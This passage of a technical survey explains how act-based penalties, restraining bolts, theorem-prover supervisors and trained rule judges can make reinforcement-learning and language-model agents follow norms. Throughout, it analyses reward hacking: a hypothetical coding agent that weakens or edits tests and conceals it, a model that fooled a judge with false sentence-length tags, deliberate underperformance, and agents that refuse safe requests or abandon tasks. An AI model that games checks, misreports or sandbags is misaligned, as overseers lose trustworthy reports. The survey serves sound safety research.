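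Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found a similar problem when they rewarded agents for obeying a rule. Their agent is a merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. One rule forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant obeys this rule at every step when it isn't at a tree, so it gets the reward almost everywhere. The agents got stuck in cycles, which prolonged the task and brought them more rewards.

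In one worked example, the merchant earns 50 for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells, with a discount factor of 0.9. The reward for each obedient step must be above 103.14 to make the merchant leave the tree alone. But it must be below 59.99 to make the merchant go to market rather than linger in a dangerous area until it reaches the damage limit, so no reward satisfies both conditions.

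A penalty for taking wood removes the second condition, because lingering no longer earns anything. Any penalty above 103.14 then works. In general, penalties alone can't total more than 0, so an agent can't use them to accumulate reward. This is a good reason to write most act signals as penalties and to use praise only for acts that the agent can't repeat or stage. But an agent that finds violations hard to avoid may learn to do very little or to end the task early.

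### Act and outcome rewards in a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) compared an act signal with an outcome signal in the same setting. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model wouldn't just recall what it had read about the game.

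As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the outcome signal is the joint payoff and the act signal penalises defecting against an opponent that has just cooperated. The penalty for such a defection is 3 here. Under either signal, the penalty for an answer that isn't a legal move is 6.

| Agent's move, opponent's move | Payoffs | Outcome signal | Act signal if the opponent cooperated last round |
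|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −3 |

The main opponent played Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move. Over 1,000 training episodes, a model that received only its own payoff learned to defect. With the act signal, the model learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. With the outcome signal, it learned to cooperate. A fourth version, which received its own payoff minus the penalty, also learned to obey this norm, although it defected about half the time overall. The signals had these effects even though the prompt asked for the highest possible score in points.

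Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. They measured "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. The model trained on the act signal had very little regret by its own standard in all four games. The model trained on the outcome signal did worse by its own standard in the games that require coordination. It cooperated almost every time, even in a game where each player gets 4 if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate. Although it was rewarded for outcomes, it had learned something closer to a rule about actions.

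The transfer test was easier for the act signal, because the norm against defecting on a cooperator requires the same behaviour in every game, while the behaviour that maximises the joint payoff changes with the payoffs. The result therefore doesn't show that act signals generalise better in every way. In the game where joint defection is best for everyone, low regret under the norm means that the model kept following a rule that no longer had much point.

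Further tests suggest that the models may have learned partly from the names and positions of the moves. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original two moves, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse, because they kept choosing the same words. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish models look more cooperative than the moral ones. The experiment shows that both kinds of signal can shape a language model's choices, but it used one small model, two moves and five training runs per condition, so it provides little evidence about norms against lying or stealing in open-ended work.

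The act signal has a practical advantage, since the designer can compute it without knowing either player's payoff. But obeying a norm doesn't guarantee a good result for the agent. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), simpler agents with the same kind of act signal cooperated with a selfish opponent that always defected, which exploited them in every run. The norm didn't require them to cooperate, since the signal is 0 for either reply to a defector. When a norm leaves a choice open, the designer may need another signal to settle it.

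### Rules that depend on what happened before

So far, each penalty has depended on one state and one action. Many rules need more than that. Suppose the coding agent has the following norms:

- It must not edit the tests.
- As an exception, it may edit a test if the user asks it to.
- If it edits a test without a request, it must disclose the edit before submitting its work.

The last norm is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, a duty that arises only after a violation. If the agent has made an unrequested edit, it must disclose the edit before submitting the work. The penalty for submitting therefore depends on the agent's history. As with the rule about reporting exactly once, the solution is to record in the state whether the agent has made such an edit and whether it has disclosed it.

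A *restraining bolt* does this automatically. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each norm as a formula in a temporal logic, which adds terms such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen. The agent learns from its usual state plus the current state of each automaton, and it receives a reward or penalty when an automaton reaches a final state.

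The original bolts rewarded obedience, which led to the cycles described above. Neufeld and colleagues instead write a formula for each violation and attach a penalty to it. Their formulas can refer to actions as well as states, since many norms prohibit an action whatever state it leads to.

The automaton for the disclosure norm starts in a state where the agent has nothing to disclose. An unrequested edit moves it to a second state, and disclosing the edit moves it back. If the agent submits its work while the automaton is in the second state, the automaton reaches its final state and the agent loses a point. For the exception, Neufeld and colleagues' method adds a reward that cancels the penalty for editing. If every penalty is 1, the act signal is as follows.

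| Course of action | Editing | Exception | Failure to disclose | Act signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit at the user's request | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrequested edit, disclosed | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Unrequested edit, concealed | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Because each norm has its own penalty, an agent that has made an unrequested edit still has a reason to disclose it. A single formula requiring the agent to obey all the norms would become false as soon as it made the edit, so disclosure would gain the agent nothing. The exception for requested edits needs exact wording. If the designer rewarded every step at which a request was open, rather than only the edit itself, the agent could keep collecting reward by leaving the request open.

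Neufeld and colleagues tested this approach on the merchant. One set of norms required it to stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, to give up its goods instead of fighting. The penalties were 5 for entering and 120 for failing to give up the goods. When the only route went through a dangerous area, the merchant entered and gave up its goods. When it later had a choice, it avoided a second dangerous area, even though that meant gathering fewer resources. It did so because the automaton resets after each violation. Without the reset, entering the second area would have brought no further penalty. In other tests, the merchant took wood only once when a rule allowed it to cut wood only if it had none, and it chose a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market before sunset.

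These tests show that penalties can express all three kinds of rule, at least in a small grid world. But Neufeld and colleagues chose the sizes of the penalties by trial and error. The penalty of 120 seems to reflect how much the merchant loses by giving up its goods rather than how serious the violation is. The number of states can also become a problem. Ten norms with three-state automata could multiply it by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, although the agent may never reach many of these states.

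### Checking actions with a theorem prover

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a different tool, the *normative supervisor*. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into logical statements and runs a theorem prover to work out which actions the norms forbid. It can also use *constitutive* norms, which state that one thing counts as another. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, fences must be white and a red fence counts as not white, so a red fence is a violation.

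For the coding agent, a constitutive norm could state that deleting a check from a test file counts as editing a test. The prover would then conclude that the norms forbid the deletion. If the user has asked for the change, the exception overrides that conclusion, because the supervisor's logic lets a more specific or higher-priority rule override a general one, so the designer doesn't need a balancing reward. Priorities also help when norms conflict. In Neufeld's example, a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital incurs no penalty if the duty to speed has priority over the speed limit.

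The supervisor can act as a kind of shield by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If every action is forbidden, it leaves only those that break the norms least. It can instead let the agent choose freely during training and penalize each forbidden action. Neufeld proves that the size of this penalty doesn't affect which policies are best under the act signal alone, since doubling every penalty doubles every total. The size does matter when the designer adds the signal to an outcome reward with a fixed weight.

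Neufeld compared the two uses in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Eating a person counted as not benevolent, and eating the ghost counted as eating a person. Eating the ghost earned 200 points, so the norms conflicted with the goal of scoring points. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| How the supervisor acted | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
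|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Blocking in test games | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about five-sixths. Blocking alone reduced it to zero, but Pac-Man played badly because it had learned a strategy that relied on moves it could no longer make. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that learns only at the gate that it may not cross private land and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route from the start. Combining penalties and blocking gave the best results. The test used only one tiny maze, but the reasoning is convincing, because penalties teach the agent to plan around a norm and blocking prevents the violations that remain.

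The supervisor doesn't handle every contrary-to-duty rule. Suppose the coding agent must attempt an honest repair and, if it doesn't, must stop and report. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the prover derives from the duty to repair that reporting and editing the tests are both forbidden. This strict conclusion overrides the duty to report, and both actions receive the same penalty. A restraining bolt with a separate penalty for each duty would penalize reporting by 1 and editing by 2. The supervisor could handle the earlier disclosure norm more easily if the state recorded the edit, because the violation and the disclosure happen at different steps.

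Restraining bolts are therefore better for deadlines and for duties that arise after violations. They also don't require running a theorem prover during training, which Neufeld and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. The supervisor is better for a large body of rules with many definitions, exceptions and priorities, because writing out every violation by hand would be error-prone.

### Cause and intention

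When Neufeld combined penalties with blocking, Pac-Man still ate one ghost in 1,000 games. It collided with the ghost just as it ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible. The ghost was not yet edible when Pac-Man chose the move, so the supervisor did not block it. Neufeld describes the ghost as eaten "by accident" but counts it as a violation in the table. Whether it should count depends on whether the norm is about what Pac-Man caused or what it was trying to do.

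Causation is hard to capture in a reward. In the earlier example of deleting customer records, the act signal had to check both that the agent had sent the command and that the records were gone. This check could still wrongly credit the agent if another program deleted the records just as the server refused the agent's command.

A natural test is whether the records would have survived if the agent had not acted. This works in the case above, but it fails if two agents send successful delete commands at the same time. Either command alone would have deleted the records, so neither agent counts as a cause under the test. Theories of *actual causation* are designed to handle such cases, for example by testing whether the deletion would depend on one command if the other had failed. To build such a test into a reward, the designer needs a way to work out what would have happened otherwise,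 such as a simulator or a causal model of the environment, because a log of what did happen is often not enough.

Accidents are less of a problem for training than for blame. If a throw hits someone half the time, a designer can penalize each hit by 1 or every throw by 0.5. The expected penalty is the same, so the best policy is too. Whether to penalize accidents at all is a more important decision, because without a penalty an agent has no reason to avoid risky moves, such as eating the pellet when the ghost is close. For norms against causing harm, it therefore makes sense to count accidents, even if nobody would blame the agent for them.

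Lying is different, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. If the coding agent reports that the tests pass because its log is out of date, it has made a mistake. A penalty for every false statement would treat this as a lie, and might teach the agent to report less. The designer can instead penalise a report that contradicts a log the agent has already read. This rule depends on what the agent has read, which the state can record, rather than on what it believes, but it also gives the agent a reason not to read the log. Another norm could require the agent to read the latest log before reporting. Even then, the agent could mislead the user with true statements, which this penalty would miss. Detecting that requires a judge that can interpret what the agent wrote.

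## Using trained judges to recognise kinds of action

A designer can write a penalty by hand when the forbidden actions are few and easy to list. But an agent that can type any command into a computer can break the same norm in countless ways. To weaken a test, for example, a coding agent can delete a check, lower a pass mark, mark the test as "skip", or swap in a fake version of the program that always returns the expected answer. Lies are even harder to list, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and misleading in another. Tennant and colleagues discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being, and point out that "harm" is very difficult to define for a robot because it means different things in different environments.

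The designer can state the norm in ordinary language and have a trained judge classify what the agent did, instead of listing actions. The designer still chooses the norm, and the judge only determines whether particular behaviour falls under it.

### From a rule to a score

Suppose the coding agent must not weaken a test unless the user asks it to. The designer can turn this rule into an act signal in five steps:

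1. Write down the rule with its exceptions and borderline cases. Correcting a spelling mistake in a test, for instance, doesn't weaken it.
2. Break the rule into *propositions*, statements that are either true or false of a piece of behaviour. Here they could be "the agent changed a test", "the new test accepts code that the old one rejected" and "the user asked for the change".
3. Collect examples and have people label each proposition as true or false. The examples should include innocent changes that look suspicious and violations that look routine.
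4. Train a model on the labels, or write instructions for an existing model and revise them until its answers match the labels. Examples held back from this step show how accurate the judge is.
5. Combine the judge's answers into a number.

Suppose the judge gives the three propositions probabilities of 0.98, 0.9 and 0.05. If they are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.84. The designer can use −0.84 as the act signal or round it to −1. The unrounded number reflects the judge's uncertainty, but it also imposes small penalties on innocent behaviour. Rounding removes those penalties, but a violation that the judge rates just below the cut-off then receives no penalty.

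Some propositions don't need a judge. An ordinary program can check whether a test file changed, and it will do so more reliably than a language model.

### Early judges in text games

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a judge trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every description of their behaviour is already labelled. The judge was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text. The judge is a "normative prior" because it biases the agent towards socially accepted behaviour.

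The researchers tested this approach in three small text-based worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery and can either beat an informant or do him a favour. The violent route is shorter, and an agent trained only on the task reward learned to prefer it. When they multiplied the task reward by the judge's score, agents took the peaceful route almost every time.

Multiplying the task reward by the judge's score failed in a post office task where a clerk lost task reward by stopping to help people. Agents trained this way almost never helped, probably because helping earned no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. Another agent, which used the judge to re-rank its options at each step, helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

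The judge was not very good. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and in the superhero world the judge reversed some of its verdicts when given one set of descriptions. On average, it rated "annoy teammates" almost as favourably as "help teammates", and "go south" less favourably than "shoot robbers". The experiment shows that a judge's scores can steer an agent, but it provides little evidence that this judge recognised kinds of action.

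*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) made such judges easier to check by labelling the morally relevant events in 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code to label the events. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it concerns the agent or others, and its degree from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The labels mark an act as bad even if something else could justify it, which suits an act signal. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent trained only on the score would learn some of them.

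Hendrycks and colleagues used these labels only for evaluation. During training, a separate language model with some knowledge of everyday morality steered the agent away from actions it classed as immoral. They report that this significantly reduced immoral behaviour while task performance stayed about the same. Because the labels don't come from the judge, they can reveal violations that the judge missed. The overall immorality score is less convincing because it adds up the degrees, which gives three attempted thefts the same score as one murder.

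### Separate verdicts on separate rules

Sparrow, a chatbot built at DeepMind, had 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not making threats. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one model to predict which replies people prefer and another, the *rule model*, to detect violations. Given a conversation and one rule, the rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule at any point. To collect labels, the researchers asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then record whether it had.

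Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but increased violations. With both models and a final step that selected the best of several replies, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations when people tried to make it do so. It improved little on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had collected less data on those rules.

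The effect of a violation also depends on how the designer combines the verdicts. In training, Glaese and colleagues averaged the scores for all the rules. With 23 rules, one certain violation lowers a perfect average only from 1 to 0.96. To select among finished replies, they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the 23 scores and takes the 23rd root, so one certain violation lowers the result to 0.

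*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) divided the rules for OpenAI's models into smaller propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user". The researchers observed that language models judge narrow propositions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their judge was an existing language model with written instructions. They labelled 518 responses to refine those instructions, whereas Sparrow needed over 14,000 labelled conversations.

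The total reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

R<sub>tot</sub>(*p*, *c*) = R<sub>rm</sub>(*p*, *c*) + Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*, *c*).

R<sub>rm</sub> is the ordinary reward for helpfulness. Each φ<sub>*i*</sub> is a number from the judge, such as the probability that a proposition is true, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated good and bad responses to the same prompts and ranked them by the rules. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each response scored at least 1 point more than any ranked below it.

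For the coding agent, suppose the designer ranks an honest report of failure, worth 0, above a pass obtained by editing the tests, worth 10. If the judge is always right, the weight on "the agent edited the tests" must be −11 or lower.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models by having members of their team label the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
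|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Added safety data labelled by people | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Added rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-based model has the advantage of refusing fewer safe requests, but a designer who cares mainly about preventing unsafe content would choose the model trained on people's labels. The combined score gives the two aims equal weight, so it depends on a value judgement as much as on measurement.

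Larger judges answered more propositions correctly, with scores of 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% across the four sizes. The smallest did worse than a coin toss would on evenly balanced questions. Models trained with smaller judges were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more safe requests. A designer who counts only violations can therefore miss that a judge is bad.

### Rubrics and records of tool use

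Rubric-based rewards apply the same method to a wider range of tasks. A *rubric* is a list of criteria with points for each. The judge checks the response against each criterion, and the points add up to a reward. For the coding agent, a rubric could cover whether the repair fixes the fault, whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether its report is accurate. To keep the act signal separate, the designer needs a subtotal for the criteria about conduct.

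Asking a judge directly for a score often gives crude results. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) found that a language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 almost always gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper got finer scores by asking whether the response followed the rule and comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". But the model had to choose between these answers even when the rule was irrelevant, for example when a rule about animal protection was applied to a conversation about cybercrime. Adding a third answer for rules that don't apply solves this problem. The designer can then leave those rules out of the average, where they would otherwise make a real violation look minor.

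For an agent that uses tools, the judge needs the whole record of commands, results and messages. The agent may truthfully report in its final message that all the tests pass, even though it weakened one of them 30 steps earlier. The judge also needs the user's original request to determine whether the agent had permission to weaken the test. If the designer splits a record that is too long to read at once, the permission and the edit may end up in different parts.

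Judging the whole record at once also makes learning harder. Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) that a single reward for a whole run credits or blames every action equally. If the coding agent takes 40 steps and weakens a test at step 12, a penalty for the run discourages all 40. Over many runs the effect on the harmless steps averages out, but the learning signal is noisy.

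The judge can reduce this noise by identifying the step where the violation happened. The training algorithm can then attach the penalty to step 12 and leave it out when updating the choices at steps 13 to 40, which can't have caused the violation. Shen and colleagues show that leaving earlier rewards out of a later action's update doesn't change the expected update.

### Rewarding honesty separately

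An agent can also report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The reward for the main answer doesn't depend on the confession, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting that it cheated.

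*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge of its answer, cheating has the higher expected reward. But the model can then easily show how it cheated, and the judge of its confession can easily check this. Even if a false denial would fool that judge half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

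In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

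In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is out of all cases, including those in which the model complied, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. In a follow-up test of whether models underperform on purpose, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score, which was the intention that made the act a violation. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask.

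Rewarding an agent for confessing to an act doesn't deter the act. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 extra point for an honest confession. Editing the tests is then worth 11, honest repair 7, and stopping 1, so editing still leads by 4 points. If the designer used confessions to penalise edits, the agent would have a reason to hide them. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding violations that the judge of the main answer missed, and for improving that judge with new examples, than as a signal for scoring the act.

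### Reasoning steps and advance approval

*Process supervision* also scores what happens before the final result, but it rewards reasoning steps for being correct. If the coding agent wrongly blames the database for a fault and then fixes the fault by luck, process supervision can catch the mistake. But it won't catch the agent reasoning that deleting a check will make the tests pass, because that reasoning is correct. A judge of conduct would flag the deletion but not the mistake about the database.

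*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses an overseer's forecast instead. At each step, the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't reinforce the action, so the agent has no incentive to learn a long scheme that the overseer can't understand, even if the scheme would eventually earn a high reward.

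In an earlier example, the coding agent could guarantee a pass worth 10 tomorrow by editing one test file today or two tomorrow, with a penalty of 1 per edit. Under *MONA*, today's edit earns −1 plus the overseer's approval, because tomorrow's 10 points don't count towards today's reward. If the overseer sees no benefit in the edit, the agent leaves the file alone. But editing two files tomorrow earns 10 − 2 = 8 immediately, compared with an expected 6 for honest repair. To prevent this, the overseer's approval for repair must exceed its approval for editing by more than 2. *MONA* accepts this one-step cheating as the easier problem to address.

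| What is scored | What it can detect or deter | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of act | Weakening a test without permission, even if the code works | An honest repair that is wrong |
| Whether a reasoning step is correct | A wrong diagnosis that leads to a lucky repair | A correct plan for cheating |
| Approval before the result is known | An early step in a scheme that the overseer doesn't understand | A forbidden act that the overseer thinks is useful |

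Judging acts one at a time can also miss patterns that appear only across many acts. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot could obey a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow follow its rules better, but also increased its measured bias on some tests. Detecting such patterns requires statistics over many conversations.

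### Vague rules, disagreement and known results

A judge is hard to train if people can't agree on what the rule means. Glaese and colleagues had people rate the same conversations against one general rule about harm and against a set of specific rules. Agreement was 0.37 on whether Sparrow had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of the specific ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

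The models showed a similar difference. A model trained on specific rules rated a randomly chosen violation as worse than a randomly chosen acceptable conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

Specific rules reduce vagueness, but they leave gaps. People looking for any kind of harm found that at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. The designer can keep a general rule to find such cases, then write new specific rules for them. Specific rules work less well for qualities that are hard to break into propositions. Mu and colleagues give the example of a good essay, and manipulation by an agent may be just as hard to define.

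Even with specific rules, labellers still disagreed a lot, with an agreement of 0.53. When training the models just described, Glaese and colleagues counted a violation if either of two labellers saw one, which makes the judge stricter. A designer worried about excessive caution could instead train the judge to predict the share of labellers who saw a violation, so that a split vote counts as 0.5.

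Neither method shows why the labellers disagree. If they were careless, more labels or better training will help. If they understood the case but interpreted the rule differently, someone has to decide what the rule means and rewrite it. Mu and colleagues describe labellers who favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. All the labellers could have agreed on that preference and still been wrong, so the designer should also review cases where they agree.

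A judge who knows how an act turned out may also let the result affect the verdict. People often judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same bias. If the judge excuses test edits whenever the software works, the act signal partly measures the outcome again, and the agent learns that violations are acceptable when they succeed.

The designer can reduce this bias by ending the record just after the act and removing scores and later test results. Results that help define the act have to stay. In the earlier deletion example, the judge needs to know whether the records are gone, but not whether the customer complained. The agent's claims of success can also mislead the judge, as the false word counts did, so the designer should remove them or have a program check them, unless the rule is about honesty.

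To test whether outcomes bias the judge, the designer can make two copies of a record that differ only in whether the project later succeeded. If the judge scores the copies differently, it is biased. The designer can then add such pairs to the training examples, with the same label on both copies.

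## Adding the signals together with weights

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to multiply the number of violations by a fixed weight *w* and subtract the result from the outcome reward, but choosing *w* is difficult.

### The smallest weight that works

For the coding agent, honest repair is worth 6 and editing the tests is worth 10 − *w*. Repair is the better choice only if 6 > 10 − *w*, so *w* must be above 4. This threshold depends on how much the agent gains by cheating, not on how serious the violation is.

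The minimum weight therefore rises with the value of success. If success is worth *V*, repair is worth 0.6*V* and editing *V* − *w*, so *w* must exceed 0.4*V*, or 40 when success is worth 100. An agent trained with a penalty of 5 per edit repairs the code when success is worth 10, but edits the tests when success is worth 100, because 95 is more than 60. Harder tasks also raise the minimum. If honest repair succeeds only one time in ten, *w* must exceed 9 even when success is worth 10.

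A very large weight can do harm because the judge that produces the act signal makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of edits and wrongly flags 10% of honest repairs. Editing is then worth 10 − 0.8*w* and repair 6 − 0.1*w*. Repair beats editing when *w* is above about 5.7, but it beats stopping, which is worth 0, only when *w* is below 60. Above 60, the agent gives up on every task because the expected penalty from false flags is larger than the reward for repair.

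With the same judge, a task worth 110 needs a weight above 62.9, and the task worth 10 needs one below 60, so no single weight works for both. The designer can scale the penalty to the reward for each task, but only if they know the stakes when they set the penalty.

The minimum weight is even higher when violations are rare. Suppose a shortcut increases the chance of an honest success from 0.6 to 0.7, which adds 1 point to the expected reward, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of accidentally overwriting a test. The agent avoids the shortcut only if *w* is above 1,000. At that weight, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% is enough to reduce the expected reward for honest repair to zero.

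### Computing the weight from the environment

In a small environment, the designer can calculate the weight instead of guessing it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this *ethical embedding*. Their reward is the task reward plus *w* times the act signal, which includes both penalties and praise. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Treat the task reward and the act signal as separate objectives, and compute the returns of every policy that is best for at least one choice of positive weights. These pairs of returns form the *convex hull*.
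2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest act score and the one with the second highest.
3. Calculate the weight at which the two policies tie, and use a weight above it.

In the garbage game, the civil policy has the highest act score and the norm-following policy has the second highest. The civil policy is better than the norm-following policy when 0.59 + 0.24*w* > 1.43 + 0.12*w*, which means *w* > 7.

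The algorithm can ignore the uncivil policy because the hull is convex, so each further point of act score requires giving up more task return than the last. Moving from the uncivil policy to the norm-following one lowers task return by 3.24 and raises the act score by 0.62, a loss of about 5.2 per point. Moving from there to the civil policy lowers task return by 0.84 and raises the act score by 0.12, a loss of 7 per point. The final move therefore determines the minimum weight.

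Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists in any finite environment with at least one ethical policy, as they define it. An unethical policy with a higher task return than an ethical one scores higher when the weight is 0 and lower when the weight is very large, so the two policies tie at some weight in between. The designer needs a weight above the highest one at which such a tie occurs. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem on strict priority, because that theorem concerns how all policies rank, not just which are best.

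The smallest sufficient weight is a useful lower bound but a risky setting. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1 to keep the agent's reward close to the original. (They give 0.71 when describing the training run, which must be a misprint because the uncivil policy is best at that weight.) At 7.1, the civil policy scores only 0.012 higher than the norm-following one. Their agent learned the difference, but an agent with noisier estimates could easily miss it.

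The method also uses the strict definition of "ethical" described earlier, which requires the agent to earn as much praise as possible. If the coding agent earns 1 point of praise for reporting a failure, raising the weight changes its best policy twice.

| Example | Low weight | Middle weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage game | Uncivil (below 5.2) | Norm-following (5.2 to 7) | Civil (above 7) |
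| Coding agent | Editing the tests (below 4) | Honest repair (4 to 6) | Stopping and reporting (above 6) |

For the coding agent, the algorithm would choose a weight just above 6, and the agent would never attempt a repair. A designer who wants repairs has to leave out the praise or pick a weight from the middle range by hand.

Computing the hull also requires a finite environment that the designer knows in detail, so nobody can do it for a language model that works with real software. Where it is possible, computing the hull in effect finds the policy that the designer wants, so little is left to learn in training. The calculation is more useful when the designer controls the rewards but someone else supplies the agent.

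### Why shaping cannot supply the penalty

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number called its *potential*, Φ(*s*), and adds the following to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor:

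F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Over a whole run, the discounted potential of each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If every final state has a potential of 0, only the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), and does not affect their ranking.

This makes it useless as a penalty for violations. Suppose the designer gives a potential of −5 to the state in which the coding agent has edited a test, and 0 to all other states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the edit. When it submits its work, it leaves that state and receives a reward of 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. This cancels the penalty, so editing is still the best option.

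If the designer keeps the −5 in place at the end of the run, the agent never gets the 5 points back, but the addition is then an ordinary penalty and the guarantee no longer applies. Potential-based shaping can still help the agent learn to repair code, for example with a potential that rises as more of the original tests pass. But this kind of shaping is designed not to change which policy is best, and an act signal has to change that.

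### Letting the weight depend on the agent's record

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weight with a *reputation* that depends on how well the agent has followed the norms. It separates mandatory norms, such as laws, from social norms learned from records of human behaviour. The system blocks any action that breaks a mandatory norm and substitutes a permitted one. The agent can break a social norm, but doing so lowers its reputation.

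Reputation, written here as ρ, runs from 0 to 1. After each action it becomes

ρ<sub>new</sub> = min(ρ + α(*e*<sup>ρ</sup> − 1) + 0.001, δ).

Here δ is 1 if the action complied with the norms and 0 if it clearly broke one, so a clear violation cuts the reputation to 0. α sets how quickly the reputation recovers. With α at 10, four compliant actions raise it from 0 to about 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and then 1. The system multiplies positive task rewards by ρ and negative ones by 2 − ρ, so when ρ is 0, the agent gets no reward for success and double the penalty for each step that carries one.

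Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent receives a reward of 100 at its goal and −1 elsewhere, and where there is a social norm against walking on the lawn. They compare the returns of three routes.

| α | Compliant steps needed to recover | Worst offending route | Less offending route | Route that avoids the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
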